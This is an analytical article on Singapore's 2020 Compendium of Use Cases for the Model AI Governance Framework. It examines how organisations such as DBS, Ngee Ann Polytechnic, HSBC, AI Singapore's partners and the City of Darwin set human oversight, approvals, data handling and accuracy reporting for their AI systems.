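# Singapore's Compendium of Use Cases for the Model AI Governance Framework

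## What is the Compendium, and what framework does it illustrate?

The Compendium of Use Cases is a two-volume collection of case studies on how organisations govern specific artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including who approves a system, what data goes into it, when a person checks its output and what customers learn about it. Two Singapore agencies published it in 2020. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the technology and media sectors, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) is the data protection regulator. The two overlap in law because the Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the PDPC. The cases illustrate the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), Singapore's voluntary guide to the responsible use of AI, first published in January 2019.

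The first volume of the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* appeared on 21 January 2020 during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. In *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference*, Singapore's communications minister, Iswaran (2020), presented it together with a second edition of the Model Framework and a self-assessment questionnaire. The volume's eight cases come from Callsign, a London company that checks users' identities online; the banks DBS and HSBC; the drug maker MSD; Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singapore college; Omada Health, a San Francisco provider of digital health coaching; UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up that predicts hospital bills; and the Asia Pacific arm of the card network Visa.

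Volume 2 followed on 15 October 2020, according to the web page for the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* (2020). It has full-length cases on four organisations: the City of Darwin in Australia, Google, Microsoft and TAIGER, a Singapore company that automates document work. A special section covers AI Singapore, a national programme that builds AI systems jointly with companies, and four of its partners: IBM Manufacturing Solutions, the dialysis provider RenalTeam, the insurer Sompo Holdings Asia and VersaFleet, which sells transport-management software. The two volumes together cover sixteen organisations, plus AI Singapore.

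### Two principles and four areas

The second edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is for organisations that deploy AI at scale, whatever their size or sector. It mainly concerns machine learning, which learns patterns from data. It excludes firms that only update off-the-shelf software that now contains some AI. Singapore has since added separate frameworks for generative AI (Civil Service College, *Governing AI*) and AI agents (Latham & Watkins, *Singapore AI Guidance*, 2026). The 2020 text still applies to more traditional systems.

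The Model Framework rests on two principles. The first is that organisations using AI to make decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI should be human-centric, so organisations should put people's well-being and safety first when they design and deploy it. The PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and asks organisations to come as close as they can. The Framework aims to turn familiar ethical principles into practical steps for companies rather than add new principles, so it groups its advice into four areas.

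The framework first covers internal governance structures, which set out who in the organisation is responsible for the AI. A typical measure is to assign each stage of deployment to particular staff or departments, and to make sure their knowledge is passed on when key people leave. Mastercard, one of the PDPC's examples, scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its data, privacy and security chiefs. Low-risk projects go ahead without that review.

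The second area is the level of human involvement in decisions. The PDPC advises organisations to weigh the harm a decision could do before choosing how closely a person must watch it, and to document the assessment and revisit it from time to time.

Operations management, the longest part, deals with data and models. One measure is to record data lineage, meaning where the data came from and how it changed before a model used it, so that staff can trace an error to its source. The PDPC does not expect organisations to apply every measure to every algorithm. It regards explainability, robustness (coping with faulty or unexpected input) and regular tuning as close to essential. It treats having outsiders reproduce results, fully documenting decisions and preparing for audits as more demanding steps for selected features. If a model is hard to explain, an organisation can instead document its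 repeatability (whether it gives the same result in the same situation). This is not equivalent to explaining the model, as the PDPC acknowledges, because a model can be consistently wrong.

The last area is stakeholder interaction and communication. An organisation might tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, or give customers a way to request a review of a decision that affected them. If a fully automated decision has a material effect, the PDPC considers it reasonable to have a human review it. The PDPC also accepts that openness has limits, since details of a fraud or money-laundering detector may help criminals evade it.

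### How much human involvement?

The PDPC distinguishes three degrees of human involvement, and the case studies use its terms throughout. With a human-in-the-loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person decides. For example, a doctor might consult an AI about an unfamiliar condition and then make the diagnosis. With a human-over-the-loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over when something unexpected happens. With a human-out-of-the-loop, the AI decides and acts with no human override, as when a shop's website suggests products.

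The boundary between a human "in" the loop and a human "over" the loop, the middle degree, is less clear than the labels suggest. The PDPC's example of the middle degree is satellite navigation, where the driver can change the settings during the trip. The example is awkward because the system proposes several routes and the driver picks one, which looks much like a human in the loop. A passage on disclosure in the first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from January 2019, even describes the user as deciding which route to take. That edition defined the middle degree only as the ability to adjust parameters while the algorithm runs, and the second edition added the supervisor who can step in.

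To choose among the three, an organisation asks how probable it is that a decision will harm the person or organisation concerned, and how severe the harm would be. Crossing the two questions gives a matrix with four cells. The PDPC works through one example, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically from customers' browsing and purchase histories:

1. The shop defines the harm: a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs.
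2. It judges the severity. This is low, because the customer still decides whether to buy.
3. It judges the probability, which may be high or low depending on how well the system works.
4. Since severity is low, the assessment points to a human-out-of-the-loop.
5. The shop reviews the choice regularly, as its estimates of harm and society's norms change.

Step 3 doesn't affect the answer, because severity alone determines it. The answer would be the same whether the recommender was good or bad. The example would fill only the bottom row of a table.

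| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity of harm | No worked answer | No worked answer |
| Low severity of harm | Human-out-of-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The matrix also has no thresholds, so organisations must decide for themselves where low severity ends and high severity begins. The PDPC leaves both the definition of harm and its calculation to context, reasoning that a hospital and a clothing shop will assess harm differently. That is a fair reason, but two banks with the same system could follow the guidance and still place it in different cells. The PDPC does call its example a simple one and suggests that organisations try the method on harder dilemmas.

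The framework also gives some guidance on high-severity harms, the top row of the matrix. In safety-critical systems, a person should be able to take control or, failing that, the system should shut down safely. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, keeps a human in the loop because a wrong recommendation could seriously harm its clients. But the PDPC also lists the feasibility of human involvement as a factor, and this can favour less involvement even when the potential harm is severe. It calls a human-in-the-loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles, though neither is obviously a low-severity setting. When the ride-hailing company Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach for matching drivers to trips, both considerations supported the choice, since it makes over 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor match rarely endangers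 anyone. The guidance has no rule for cases where severity and feasibility favour different levels of human involvement.

Step 1 also matters a great deal. In the first edition, the PDPC extended the shop example to a recommender that keeps promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and said the shop should consider adjusting the system because diabetes is a growing concern. The second edition drops this case and keeps only the general advice to review. Yet it was the most instructive part of the example, because the harm builds up over many purchases, each freely made and fairly harmless on its own, so a shop that defines harm as an unwanted suggestion will miss it.

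On a summary page at the front of Volume 1 of the Compendium, the PDPC simplifies the matrix further by combining the severity and probability of harm into a single quantity and relating it to the level of human involvement. This version is easier to understand, but it hides the difficult case in the original matrix where harm is severe but unlikely.

### From Annex C to a separate collection

The Compendium grew out of Annex C, a single use case at the end of the Model Framework's first edition. The annex describes UCARE.AI, whose software estimated patients' bills before admission at four private hospitals in Singapore owned by the Parkway Pantai group. It reports that the estimates were four times as accurate as the hospitals' previous ones, then explains how the company's practices fit the framework's guidance.

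Annex C does not always follow the framework. It groups UCARE.AI's practices under values such as fairness and accountability rather than under the four areas. It also describes the software as a human-out-of-the-loop system but, a few paragraphs later, mentions a manual override that lets people terminate the algorithms. The first edition's definition of human-out-of-the-loop excludes systems with a human override.

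In the second edition, the PDPC removed Annex C and pointed readers to the Compendium, where UCARE.AI reappeared as one of eight cases. The PDPC also placed short company illustrations in the text of the Model Framework. Each illustration shows one practice, or a few related ones, next to the relevant advice, while a Compendium case is meant to cover an organisation's practices in all four areas. MSD has one of each. Its illustration uses Jennie, a chatbot that answers employees' IT questions and transfers them to a person after three failed attempts, as an example of communication with users. Its Compendium case is about a different system that predicts which employees are likely to leave, and it covers topics from staff training to the choice of data.

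The third document launched in Davos was the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), which IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum and with contributions from over 60 organisations. Published as the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), it is a questionnaire that organisations use to compare their practices with the Model Framework. The questions cover the purpose of the AI first, then the four areas. For example, organisations answer whether they have assessed the impact on the people the system affects, and whether they can explain how the model arrives at a prediction. The guide lists practices to consider beside the questions and warns organisations not to attempt them all.

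ISAGO refers its users to the Compendium for comparison cases when they weigh the costs and benefits of a planned system. Some practices also appear in both documents. ISAGO suggests letting a model's statistical confidence determine when staff must review a result, as DBS describes doing in its Compendium case, and creating a specialised post for ethics and data protection, as MSD did. ISAGO presents these options without naming any organisation, whereas the Compendium gives a name and setting for each, so a reader can at least see what kind of organisation found them workable.

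### Fifteen companies, "implemented or aligned"

The subheading of IMDA's press release, *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), was "Fifteen global companies have taken up Singapore's AI Model Governance Framework". IMDA named only some of them, but the total can be worked out from the documents published that week. Volume 1 of the Compendium covers eight organisations. The illustrations in the Model Framework also feature eight: the network-security firm CUJO AI, Mastercard, Suade Labs, Grab, the recruitment-technology firm pymetrics, Symphony AyasdiAI (which helps banks to build models), Facebook and MSD. MSD is in both groups, so the total is fifteen. One of the fifteen is a polytechnic, not a company, and a footnote to the same release gives the figure as "over fifteen organisations". Iswaran spoke of releasing the Compendium "together with these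 organisations", although seven of the fifteen have no case in it.

"Taken up" is stronger than the documents' own claim. According to the PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020), the organisations "implemented or aligned" their AI governance with "all sections" of the guidance. The introductions to both volumes repeat this wording almost exactly. They give no other selection criteria, and the second adds only that more organisations had come forward to share their practices.

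"Implemented" suggests that an organisation acted on the guidance, while "aligned" requires only that its practices match the guidance, whatever their origin. Several of the practices are older than the Model Framework. Parkway Pantai's hospitals were already using UCARE.AI's tool in November 2018, two months before the first edition came out. HSBC built its controls on American guidance for banks about the risks of relying on models. DBS spent almost two years developing and testing its system, so the work must have begun before the first edition. In Volume 2, Google's case is based on AI principles from 2018 and Microsoft's on principles from 2016. These cases are consistent with the PDPC's wording, but a case in the Compendium is not, by itself, evidence that the Model Framework changed anyone's behaviour.

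The companies' practices may also have influenced the guidance, which could partly explain why a practice matches it. The PDPC drew on companies' experience when it revised the guidance, and in the second edition it thanks all eight illustration companies for their feedback, along with DBS and UCARE.AI from Volume 1.

"Implemented" seems the better word in some cases. Ngee Ann Polytechnic piloted its admissions system in July 2019, six months after the first edition, and says it checked its processes against the Model Framework before deployment. The City of Darwin reports that it adopted the Model Framework and tried ISAGO. Even then, "all sections" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because the PDPC lets organisations adopt only the elements relevant to them. An organisation can touch on all four areas and leave out most of the measures within them.

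## What did the eight organisations in Volume 1 report?

Only two of the eight cases in Volume 1 include an accuracy figure for the system: 76% at Ngee Ann Polytechnic and 82% at UCARE.AI. Most of it is about committees, approvals, data handling and staff training. The PDPC disclaims responsibility for any inaccuracy in the volume, so readers must rely largely on each organisation's own account.

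### DBS Bank

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, uses a system of fixed rules to look for money laundering. When a transaction matches a rule, the system raises an alert and an analyst investigates. Most alerts are false positives, where the transaction turns out to be innocent. In *The Future Of Work Now*, a Forbes article written with Thomas Davenport, Miller (2020) put the share at up to 98% at DBS and most other banks. Regulators in most countries still require such rules, so DBS kept them and added a machine-learning filter that scores each alert.

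DBS does not review alerts that the filter marks as false with high confidence. Staff review those marked with low confidence, and investigate alerts with a high risk rating in detail. DBS describes this as human-over-the-loop, since staff can step in. That is fair for the system as a whole, but nobody looks at the alerts that the filter dismisses. According to the PDPC, DBS weighed efficiency against "the impact of false positives being missed out", which seems to be a slip, because the filter is meant to dismiss false positives. The risk is that it also dismisses a real case of laundering, which would be a false negative.

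A committee of senior leaders from different units oversees how DBS uses data. Its process covers the law, security and data quality, then the bank's own principles (data use should be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable), and finally the technical requirements for models. The Global Rules and Models Committee, part of the legal and compliance group, reviewed the filter's evaluation and deployment. The head of that group then gave final approval.

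DBS used three separate sets of alerts. The last set came from a parallel run, in which the old process continued alongside the new one until the bank trusted the results. The last column shows the totals divided by the number of months.

| Purpose | Alerts | Customers | Period | Alerts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | about 8,000 | about 4,000 | 12 months | about 670 |
| Back-testing | about 4,500 | about 3,000 | 6 months | 750 |
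| Parallel run | about 4,600 | about 2,500 | 4 months | 1,150 |

DBS says that it used full datasets rather than samples, to reduce bias. If the training data was complete, alerts arrived about 70% faster during the parallel run than during the training year, and the PDPC does not explain why. The rules may have changed, or the bank may have monitored more accounts. Either could make the filter less accurate, because a filter trained on one mix of alerts can do worse on another. Full datasets also don't correct past mistakes. The filter learns partly from old reports of suspicious activity, so if analysts habitually overlooked one kind of laundering, it may learn to overlook it too. Since it only processes alerts, it can't find anything the rules didn't flag.

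DBS does not say how many alerts it saved or how many suspicious cases it missed. The missed cases matter more, because at a false-positive rate of 98%, a filter that dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time but catch no real cases. At that rate, the 4,600 alerts in the parallel run would include only about 90 real cases. Each miss would therefore lower recall (the share of real cases caught) by about one percentage point, so even a good result would be rather uncertain.

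The bank does not publish details of the filter, so that criminals cannot learn to avoid it. That is a good reason to hide how the filter works, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. HSBC has released totals for a different anti-money-laundering system, which produced 60% fewer alerts and found two to four times as much suspicious activity, according to Google Cloud's *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*. These are a vendor's promotional figures, but they reveal little about how to evade the system.

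DBS probably has similar numbers. It tracks the filter's performance every month against the results from training and testing, and its machine learning team reviews the model every six months. The Global Rules and Models Committee must approve any tuning. A dashboard shows the results to senior management, the board and regulators such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

Miller reports that by October 2020 the filter had been in use for just over a year, so it was only a few months old when Volume 1 appeared. By then analysts could handle about a third more cases in the same time. They were also using two other new tools, one that maps links between suspicious parties and one that gathers the relevant records on a single screen. The gain came from all three tools together, and it is not known how much the filter contributed.

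The article also differs from the Compendium on what happens to the lowest-risk alerts. Miller writes that they "can wait", which implies that a person eventually decides on them, while the PDPC reports that DBS does not review alerts that are very probably false. A DBS manager told Miller that the bank did not think it could remove human judgement from final decisions, which fits Miller's account better than the PDPC's.

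### Ngee Ann Polytechnic

Each year Ngee Ann Polytechnic offers some places to students before they have their final grades, based on their aptitude and interests. Applicants write up to 600 characters about their chosen course and 1,000 about their talents and achievements, about 270 words in all. Lecturers used to read these and decide whom to interview. In July 2019 three schools (business and accountancy, film and media studies, and health sciences) began using EVA, a virtual assistant developed with the Singapore company impress.ai, for the first reading. The company makes recruitment software, and Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at DBS Bank* describes how DBS uses it to screen job candidates.

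The polytechnic's management, chaired by the principal, gives final approval for all AI systems. Its Academic Affairs Office oversaw EVA and worked with impress.ai and the schools. EVA selected applicants for interview based on their write-ups. Lecturers then read the write-ups of all the applicants it had not selected and could still invite them to interview. EVA also chatted online with applicants about their interests and strengths. Lecturers used the answers when reviewing the applicants EVA had not selected, and interviewers used them to prepare questions.

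The polytechnic calls this human-over-the-loop, but human involvement depended on the outcome. EVA could send an applicant to an interview on its own, but only a lecturer could reject one. This seems sensible, since a wrongly rejected applicant loses more than an interviewer who spends time on a weak applicant. Offers still depended on the interview and portfolio.

The second reading used up most of the time that EVA saved. Shortly before the pilot, Ngee Ann Polytechnic (2019) said in a media release that EVA was expected to cut the review of over 4,000 applications from about 470 hours to two. EVA did finish in two hours, but the PDPC puts the total saving at 135 hours after counting the manual review. That left about 335 hours of work, a reduction of 29%.

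The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many applicants EVA selected. Reading 4,000 applications in 470 hours takes about seven minutes each. If rereading took just as long, the 335 hours covered about 2,850 applications, and EVA selected the other 1,150 or so. As long as lecturers reread every rejection, EVA saves reading time only on the applicants it accepts. A more accurate model would save more time only if it also accepted more people.

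Applicants also spent time on EVA. Ngee Ann Polytechnic told them to expect a separate chat of about 30 minutes for each school they applied to. One chat per application would total about 2,000 hours, far more than the staff saved, although the polytechnic presented the chat as an extra chance for applicants to show their strengths.

According to The New Paper's *Ngee Ann Poly uses AI to shortlist EAE applicants* (2019), EVA picked write-ups similar to those that the polytechnic had shortlisted over the previous three years. Its 76% accuracy therefore measures how often it matched past lecturers' choices, whether or not those choices were good. The figure does not show how well applicants would have done on the course. If the lecturers had unfairly favoured a certain style of writing, a model that copied that preference would score higher.

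The PDPC also doesn't report how many applicants the lecturers used to shortlist, which makes the 76% figure hard to judge. If they shortlisted half, a model that rejected everyone would be right 50% of the time, and 76% would be a clear improvement. If they shortlisted 29%, the share that EVA seems to have selected, rejecting everyone would be right 71% of the time. It would also help to know how many applicants the lecturers selected after EVA passed them over, but the PDPC doesn't report that either.

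The polytechnic trained the model on write-ups from students taking O-levels, Singapore's secondary-school examinations, between 2016 and 2018. It then validated the model on 2018 applicants from the Institute of Technical Education, a vocational college. The PDPC says this reduced selection bias because the data represented both groups. But the training data included no vocational students, so the model was more likely to be wrong about them. Validating it on that group was a good test, but the PDPC gives only one accuracy figure and does not specify which group it is for. The polytechnic also excluded names and email addresses from the model, though the write-ups can still reveal a lot about a student's background.

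Before choosing its model, the polytechnic tried simpler methods, including one that counts words and ignores their order. It settled on BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. A footnote in Volume 1 wrongly attributes this ability to recurrent and convolutional neural networks. BERT is a Transformer, as the T in its name indicates, and uses attention to relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. Recurrent networks process text one word at a time, and convolutional networks combine neighbouring words in short stretches. The mistake did not harm applicants, but it is awkward because the case credits impress.ai with explaining the model to the polytechnic.

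BERT also made individual decisions harder to explain than a word count would have. Frank Guan of the Singapore Institute of Technology told The New Paper about this problem and said AI might also misjudge nuances of language. The PDPC does not report how much accuracy the polytechnic would have lost with a simpler model.

The polytechnic told applicants that EVA would review their write-ups and sent them a video explaining its role. It reports that 92% were satisfied, but applicants gave their ratings at the end of the chat, while shortlisting was still under way. The figure therefore reflects their experience of the chat rather than their view of the decision.

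EVA continued after the pilot. Ngee Ann Polytechnic's *Digital Assistants*, an undated web page, describes it as a guide through the application process, including write-ups and competency or profiling tests. In the polytechnic's *Who learns on a Smart Campus*, also undated, an imaginary student reaches the interview stage "with the help of" EVA. Neither description updates the 76% figure or confirms that lecturers still reread every unselected write-up, which the polytechnic told The New Paper in 2019 they would continue to do. The polytechnic's *EAE Playbook* (2025), a guide for applicants, still asks for the same two write-ups.

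### Advice to staff at HSBC, MSD and Omada Health

HSBC used a neural network to score loan applicants and sort them into risk tiers. Staff approved or declined each loan after considering the score alongside facts such as debt relative to income, which makes this a human-in-the-loop system. One team developed the model, another validated it, and the chief risk officer for retail banking and wealth management approved it after confirming that the validators' concerns had been addressed. The separation of roles is strong, but the checks for bias are less convincing. The PDPC says HSBC used k-fold and bootstrap validation to rule out bias in the results. These methods test a model repeatedly on different parts or random resamples of the data, so they mainly show whether its performance is stable. A stable model can still treat one group unfairly, and detecting this requires comparing groups.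 Customers could appeal, but HSBC was still only planning to notify them when it used AI, so some may not have known there was a score to question. The bank gives no figures for loan defaults or for how often staff departed from the score.

MSD's model predicted which employees at one of its offices were likely to leave. Only selected leaders could see the results, and the model could not trigger any action itself, because a wrong prediction might lead to unfair treatment, for example over benefits. MSD's specialist in AI ethics and data protection oversaw the techniques for explaining the scores, but the PDPC does not say who approved the model. The project team left out gender and ethnicity, but other data can still act as a proxy for them. For example, time spent in a position, one of the PDPC's sample features, could partly stand in for gender if women at the office had taken more career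 breaks. To check, the team would need to keep gender data for testing and compare the scores of men and women. The PDPC mentions no such comparison and gives no accuracy figure. Accuracy would be hard to interpret once managers acted on the scores, because a flagged employee who stayed might have been wrongly flagged or persuaded to stay. User-experience staff passed employees' concerns to management, but the PDPC does not report that MSD told employees about the scoring.

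At Omada Health, the AI suggested messages for health coaches to send to people with conditions such as type 2 diabetes. It used participants' weight, food and exercise data, and their past responses to different tones and instructions. A coach reviewed each message before sending it. The programme had reached 300,000 participants. The director of data science headed the group accountable for Omada's AI governance, an arrangement less independent than HSBC's. A separate risk committee of security, privacy, compliance and legal officers met every quarter, but the PDPC does not say who approved the model. The coaches' review is a safeguard only if they have time to change poor suggestions, and the system was partly meant to make better use of their time. Omada does not report how often coaches changed or rejected messages, or give figures for participants' health, although it tied its revenue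 to results such as weight loss. Participants could learn about the suggestions from a blog post, but many may never have read it.

### Predictions for other organisations: UCARE.AI, Visa and Callsign

UCARE.AI's bill estimates for the Parkway hospitals had an "average aggregate accuracy of 82%", but the PDPC does not define the term. It could mean that 82% of bills came close to the estimate, or that estimates were off by 18% on average. Two data scientists built competing models for each project, and executives, medical advisers, the client and a quality team checked the results before deployment. The case study doesn't include a degree of human involvement, although the PDPC claims that the organisations followed all sections of the Model Framework. Financial counsellors did go through the estimates with patients. For six procedures, including the removal of tonsils and gallbladders, Parkway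 promised to charge the estimated price even if the patient needed additional treatment. This promise shifted the risk of a low estimate from the patient to the hospital, and is better evidence of Parkway's confidence in the estimates than the 82% figure. UCARE.AI also claims that its predictions are objective and consistent, and so spare patients from human bias. This argument is weak because a model trained on past bills can consistently reproduce any unfair charging in them.

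Visa's Travel Predict scored each payment card by how likely its holder was to travel. Banks combined the scores with other information, such as the results of past promotions, to decide who would receive travel offers. Visa describes this as human-over-the-loop and argues that it could not review forecasts for millions of cards by hand. The stakes are fairly low, since a wrong score usually means an irrelevant or missed offer. Visa had processes for reviewing data use, privacy and model risks, but the PDPC does not name any individual or committee that approved Travel Predict. Visa gave the banks figures for accuracy and precision (the share of cards flagged as likely to be used for travel that were then used for it), but Volume 1 does not include them. Visa's explanations were also for the banks, and the PDPC does not report what cardholders learned about the scoring.

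Callsign's software helps banks and other clients verify users' identities from their device, location and behaviour. Its Design Authority, with representatives from several teams and the technology, security and information offices, approved every model. Callsign avoided recording the specific keys or PINs that people entered, and disguised usernames and locations. It used a human-over-the-loop approach during development, but worked with each client to set the level of human involvement after deployment. The PDPC lists the client's appetite for risk, its customers' experience and its operating costs as considerations, and in every example the client chooses less human involvement. A bank might do so because customers are dissatisfied, because handling their feedback is expensive, or because interrupting a corporate transaction could have serious consequences. Under the Model Framework,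 organisations should start from the harm to the person affected, and the serious consequences of an interruption could equally justify more human checking. Callsign reports no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the software blocked genuine users or let impostors in.

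## What did Volume 2 add?

Volume 2 added two kinds of organisation that Volume 1 lacked. AI Singapore is a national programme that builds AI for companies, so the builder and the user share the decisions about each system. The City of Darwin is a local government whose cameras record everyone who passes through the city centre, whether or not they have agreed. The remaining cases cover Google, Microsoft and TAIGER, which supply AI to others, as UCARE.AI, Visa and Callsign do in Volume 1.

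### AI Singapore's 100 Experiments

AI Singapore launched its main programme, 100 Experiments, in October 2017. A company proposes a problem that no product on the market can solve and contributes half of the resources, and AI Singapore's researchers build a solution within 9 to 18 months. By October 2020 the programme had engaged over 260 companies and started over 50 projects, according to the PDPC. Each proposal goes through four stages:

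1. Engineers and business staff assess whether AI would be worth more than a simpler solution, such as ordinary data analysis or redesigned software.
2. Engineers check whether the company has enough data of sufficient quality.
3. Engineers and the company write a joint technical proposal and assess it against AI Singapore's protocols on data governance, the integrity of models, and unlawful or unethical use.
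4. A committee made up of the Director of AI Innovation and five heads of engineering departments reviews the application.

The director then puts the project to a vote of the management committee. Project teams also use a checklist based partly on the Model Framework and ISAGO, so in this case the guidance clearly shaped an organisation's procedures. Stage 1 is especially useful because a company can conclude at that point that it doesn't need AI.

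The ethical assessment is less independent. The engineers and the company write the proposal that the assessment relies on, and both want the project to go ahead. The approval committee consists entirely of technical managers. The management committee is broader, but the members that the PDPC lists are AI Singapore's chairman, lead investigator and directors. All of these checks come before anyone builds the system. AI Singapore later tests the model, but the PDPC describes no second vote before a company starts using it.

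AI Singapore divides its data into training and test sets by stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix of cases similar in both. The PDPC says this ensures there is no data leakage, meaning that the model learns nothing in training that gives away the test answers. Random sampling can't guarantee this, because if one patient has several records, they may be split between the two sets, and the model may do well on the test by recognising the patient.

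### The four industry projects

IBM Manufacturing Solutions wanted to know which batches of hardware were likely to contain defects. Its quality engineers used to judge this from the return rates of similar products, which was slow and gave inconsistent results. AI Singapore built a deep-learning model that predicts this from the number of failed items in a batch and the types of defect. The engineers reviewed every prediction at first (human-in-the-loop), and later only the batches that the model marked as high-risk (human-over-the-loop).

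The PDPC reports that the model's predictions were 85% consistent with actual defect rates, against a target of 80%, and that an assessment took a few minutes instead of 30. IBM accepts some false positives because it would rather recheck a good batch than sell a bad one. But engineers now skip the batches that the model marks as low-risk, so the more serious error is marking a bad batch as low-risk. The PDPC doesn't say how much of the remaining 15% was false alarms and how much was missed bad batches. IBM could have measured this while its engineers were still checking every batch, which is a good reason to begin with full review.

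RenalTeam runs dialysis centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Its nurses decide whether to advise patients to seek medical attention, and they use the model's predictions as a second opinion. The model predicts which patients will be in hospital within a week (the period given in AI Singapore's *Supporting Our Healthcare Workers and Kidney Disease Patients*, 2019). The nurses make the final decision, so the system is human-in-the-loop.

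One of the two apprentices who developed the model explains its design in AI Singapore's *Predicting Hospitalisation of Kidney Dialysis Patients with AI*. The apprentices converted raw readings into medical categories, such as low, healthy or high blood pressure. To capture trends, they averaged readings over 12 sessions, or about a month, and gave recent sessions more weight. They also counted past hospital stays, which strongly predict future ones. Doctors' discharge notes didn't improve the predictions, perhaps because they repeated information already in the readings.

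For one month, the nurses recorded which patients they expected to go to hospital. AI Singapore ran the same patients' data through the model and compared both sets of predictions with what happened. The model's precision was 36% better, but neither the PDPC nor AI Singapore gives its recall. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that 30 patients go to hospital during the month:

| Invented example | Patients flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Patients missed | Recall |
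|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 20 | 11 | 55% | 19 | 37% |
| Model A | 24 | 18 | 75% | 12 | 60% |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 75% | 27 | 10% |

Both models have 36% better precision than the nurses. Model A also finds more of the patients who need help, but Model B finds far fewer because it flags only the most obvious cases. A false alarm takes up some of a nurse's time, while a missed patient may get treatment too late, so recall is probably more important than precision here. In 2019 AI Singapore described the model's performance as "comparable" with the medical team's. That would make sense if its precision was better but its recall was not, but we can't tell from the published figures.

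The trial also compared the model against the nurses, although the centres use them together. Nurses who see the predictions might improve, or they might trust the model too much.

AI Singapore reports that the hospitalisation rate fell significantly during the trial, even though the nurses couldn't see the predictions, and then rose again. The apprentice suggests that the nurses examined patients more closely because they knew they were competing with an AI, and thinks chance is unlikely because the rate went back up. But the rate would also return to normal after a chance dip, and the account mentions no comparison group. If the nurses did prevent some hospital stays, the trial may have understated their precision, since a patient they correctly flagged and helped in time would count as a false positive.

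The centres have since built the model into their systems, and senior nurses reassess the patients it flags, according to AI Singapore's *Improving Medical Outcomes of Kidney Dialysis Patients*. RenalTeam handed further development to an associated company, RenalWorks, in July 2019. In May 2020 Singapore's competition regulator cleared the dialysis group Fresenius Medical Care to buy RenalTeam (CCCS, 2020). Volume 2 came out five months later and doesn't mention the planned purchase, although a new owner could change who is responsible for the model.

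The insurer Sompo Holdings Asia used AI to look for suspicious personal accident claims. AI Singapore trained the model on over 2,000 claims from 2018, including details such as the payment amount and the location of the accident. Sompo pays low-risk claims immediately and sends high-risk ones to its investigators. The model can apparently approve claims without human involvement but not reject them, much like Ngee Ann Polytechnic's EVA.

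When AI Singapore and Sompo studied the model's errors, they found that some claims were mislabelled. After they corrected the labels and gave the model more features, its accuracy rose by 12%. The PDPC doesn't give the starting accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the corrected labels alone. If the model had rightly cleared a claim that was mislabelled as suspicious, its prediction would count as correct once the label was fixed, without any change to the model.

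The PDPC also credits the system with "100% fraud detection coverage". This means the model processes every claim, not that it catches every fraud, and Sompo's staff already reviewed every claim before the model was introduced. Speed is the more convincing benefit, as 10 to 20% of customers received their money within minutes. The model ran only twice a day, so this time was presumably counted from when it scored the claim. There are no figures for how many honest customers had to wait for an investigation.

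VersaFleet, which sells software for planning delivery routes, wanted to recalculate routes quickly when a driver or vehicle became unavailable. The routes also had to comply with local labour rules, such as a 30-minute break for every two hours of driving. AI Singapore built a prototype, and users could override its suggestions until a vehicle was dispatched. The PDPC gives no measurements of cost or distance saved. It says the four projects exceeded the companies' expectations and led to models the companies "adapted or deployed", but VersaFleet was still planning to refine the prototype and "might potentially" use parts of it.

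### City of Darwin

Darwin, the capital of Australia's Northern Territory, installed cameras, sensors, public Wi-Fi and smart street lights in a A$10 million project called Switching on Darwin. The PDPC counts 138 new cameras, while the City of Darwin's *Switching on Darwin* web page gives 112. A vendor's software turns the video into anonymised data on how people and vehicles move, which the city uses for planning. The city calls this human-in-the-loop because staff review the reports and the software makes no decisions.

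This is reasonable for the software, since a pedestrian count is unlikely to harm anyone. The footage poses a greater risk because law enforcement agencies can access personally identifiable information from the cameras, and the PDPC describes no limits on how they use it.

The main local dispute was about facial recognition. The PDPC says the analytics software does not offer facial recognition, and that an outside privacy consultant confirmed in December 2019 that the city was not using it. But The New Daily's *Darwin council promises not to use CCTV facial recognition technology* (2019) reports that the cameras were capable of it. The council had included facial recognition in its application for federal money without consulting the public, and Darwin's was the only one of the federal programme's 81 grants to include it.

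The city replied that it didn't use the capability and didn't expect to need it. Josh Sattler, its general manager for innovation, told The New Daily that it would still have to comply with a request from a state or federal agency. *City of Darwin reassures on safety and privacy* (Nally, 2019) reports that the council had also said facial recognition was not part of its strategy. These statements describe only the city's intentions, so they don't rule out later use. The City of Darwin web page goes further, saying the system "does not include facial recognition". That is hard to reconcile with a council spokesperson's statement to The New Daily that all the smart cameras had the capability built in.

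The privacy assessment came only after the project had been completed in May 2019. Elise Thomas, a researcher at the International Cyber Policy Centre, told The New Daily it was concerning that privacy was being assessed once the system was already in use. The territory's information commissioner, Peter Shoyer, was confident that the law protected residents. The city's chief executive promised to publish the findings, according to Council News' *City of Darwin's smart technology framework to ensure community safety and privacy* (2019). The PDPC reports the consultant's favourable conclusions but doesn't say whether the city published the findings.

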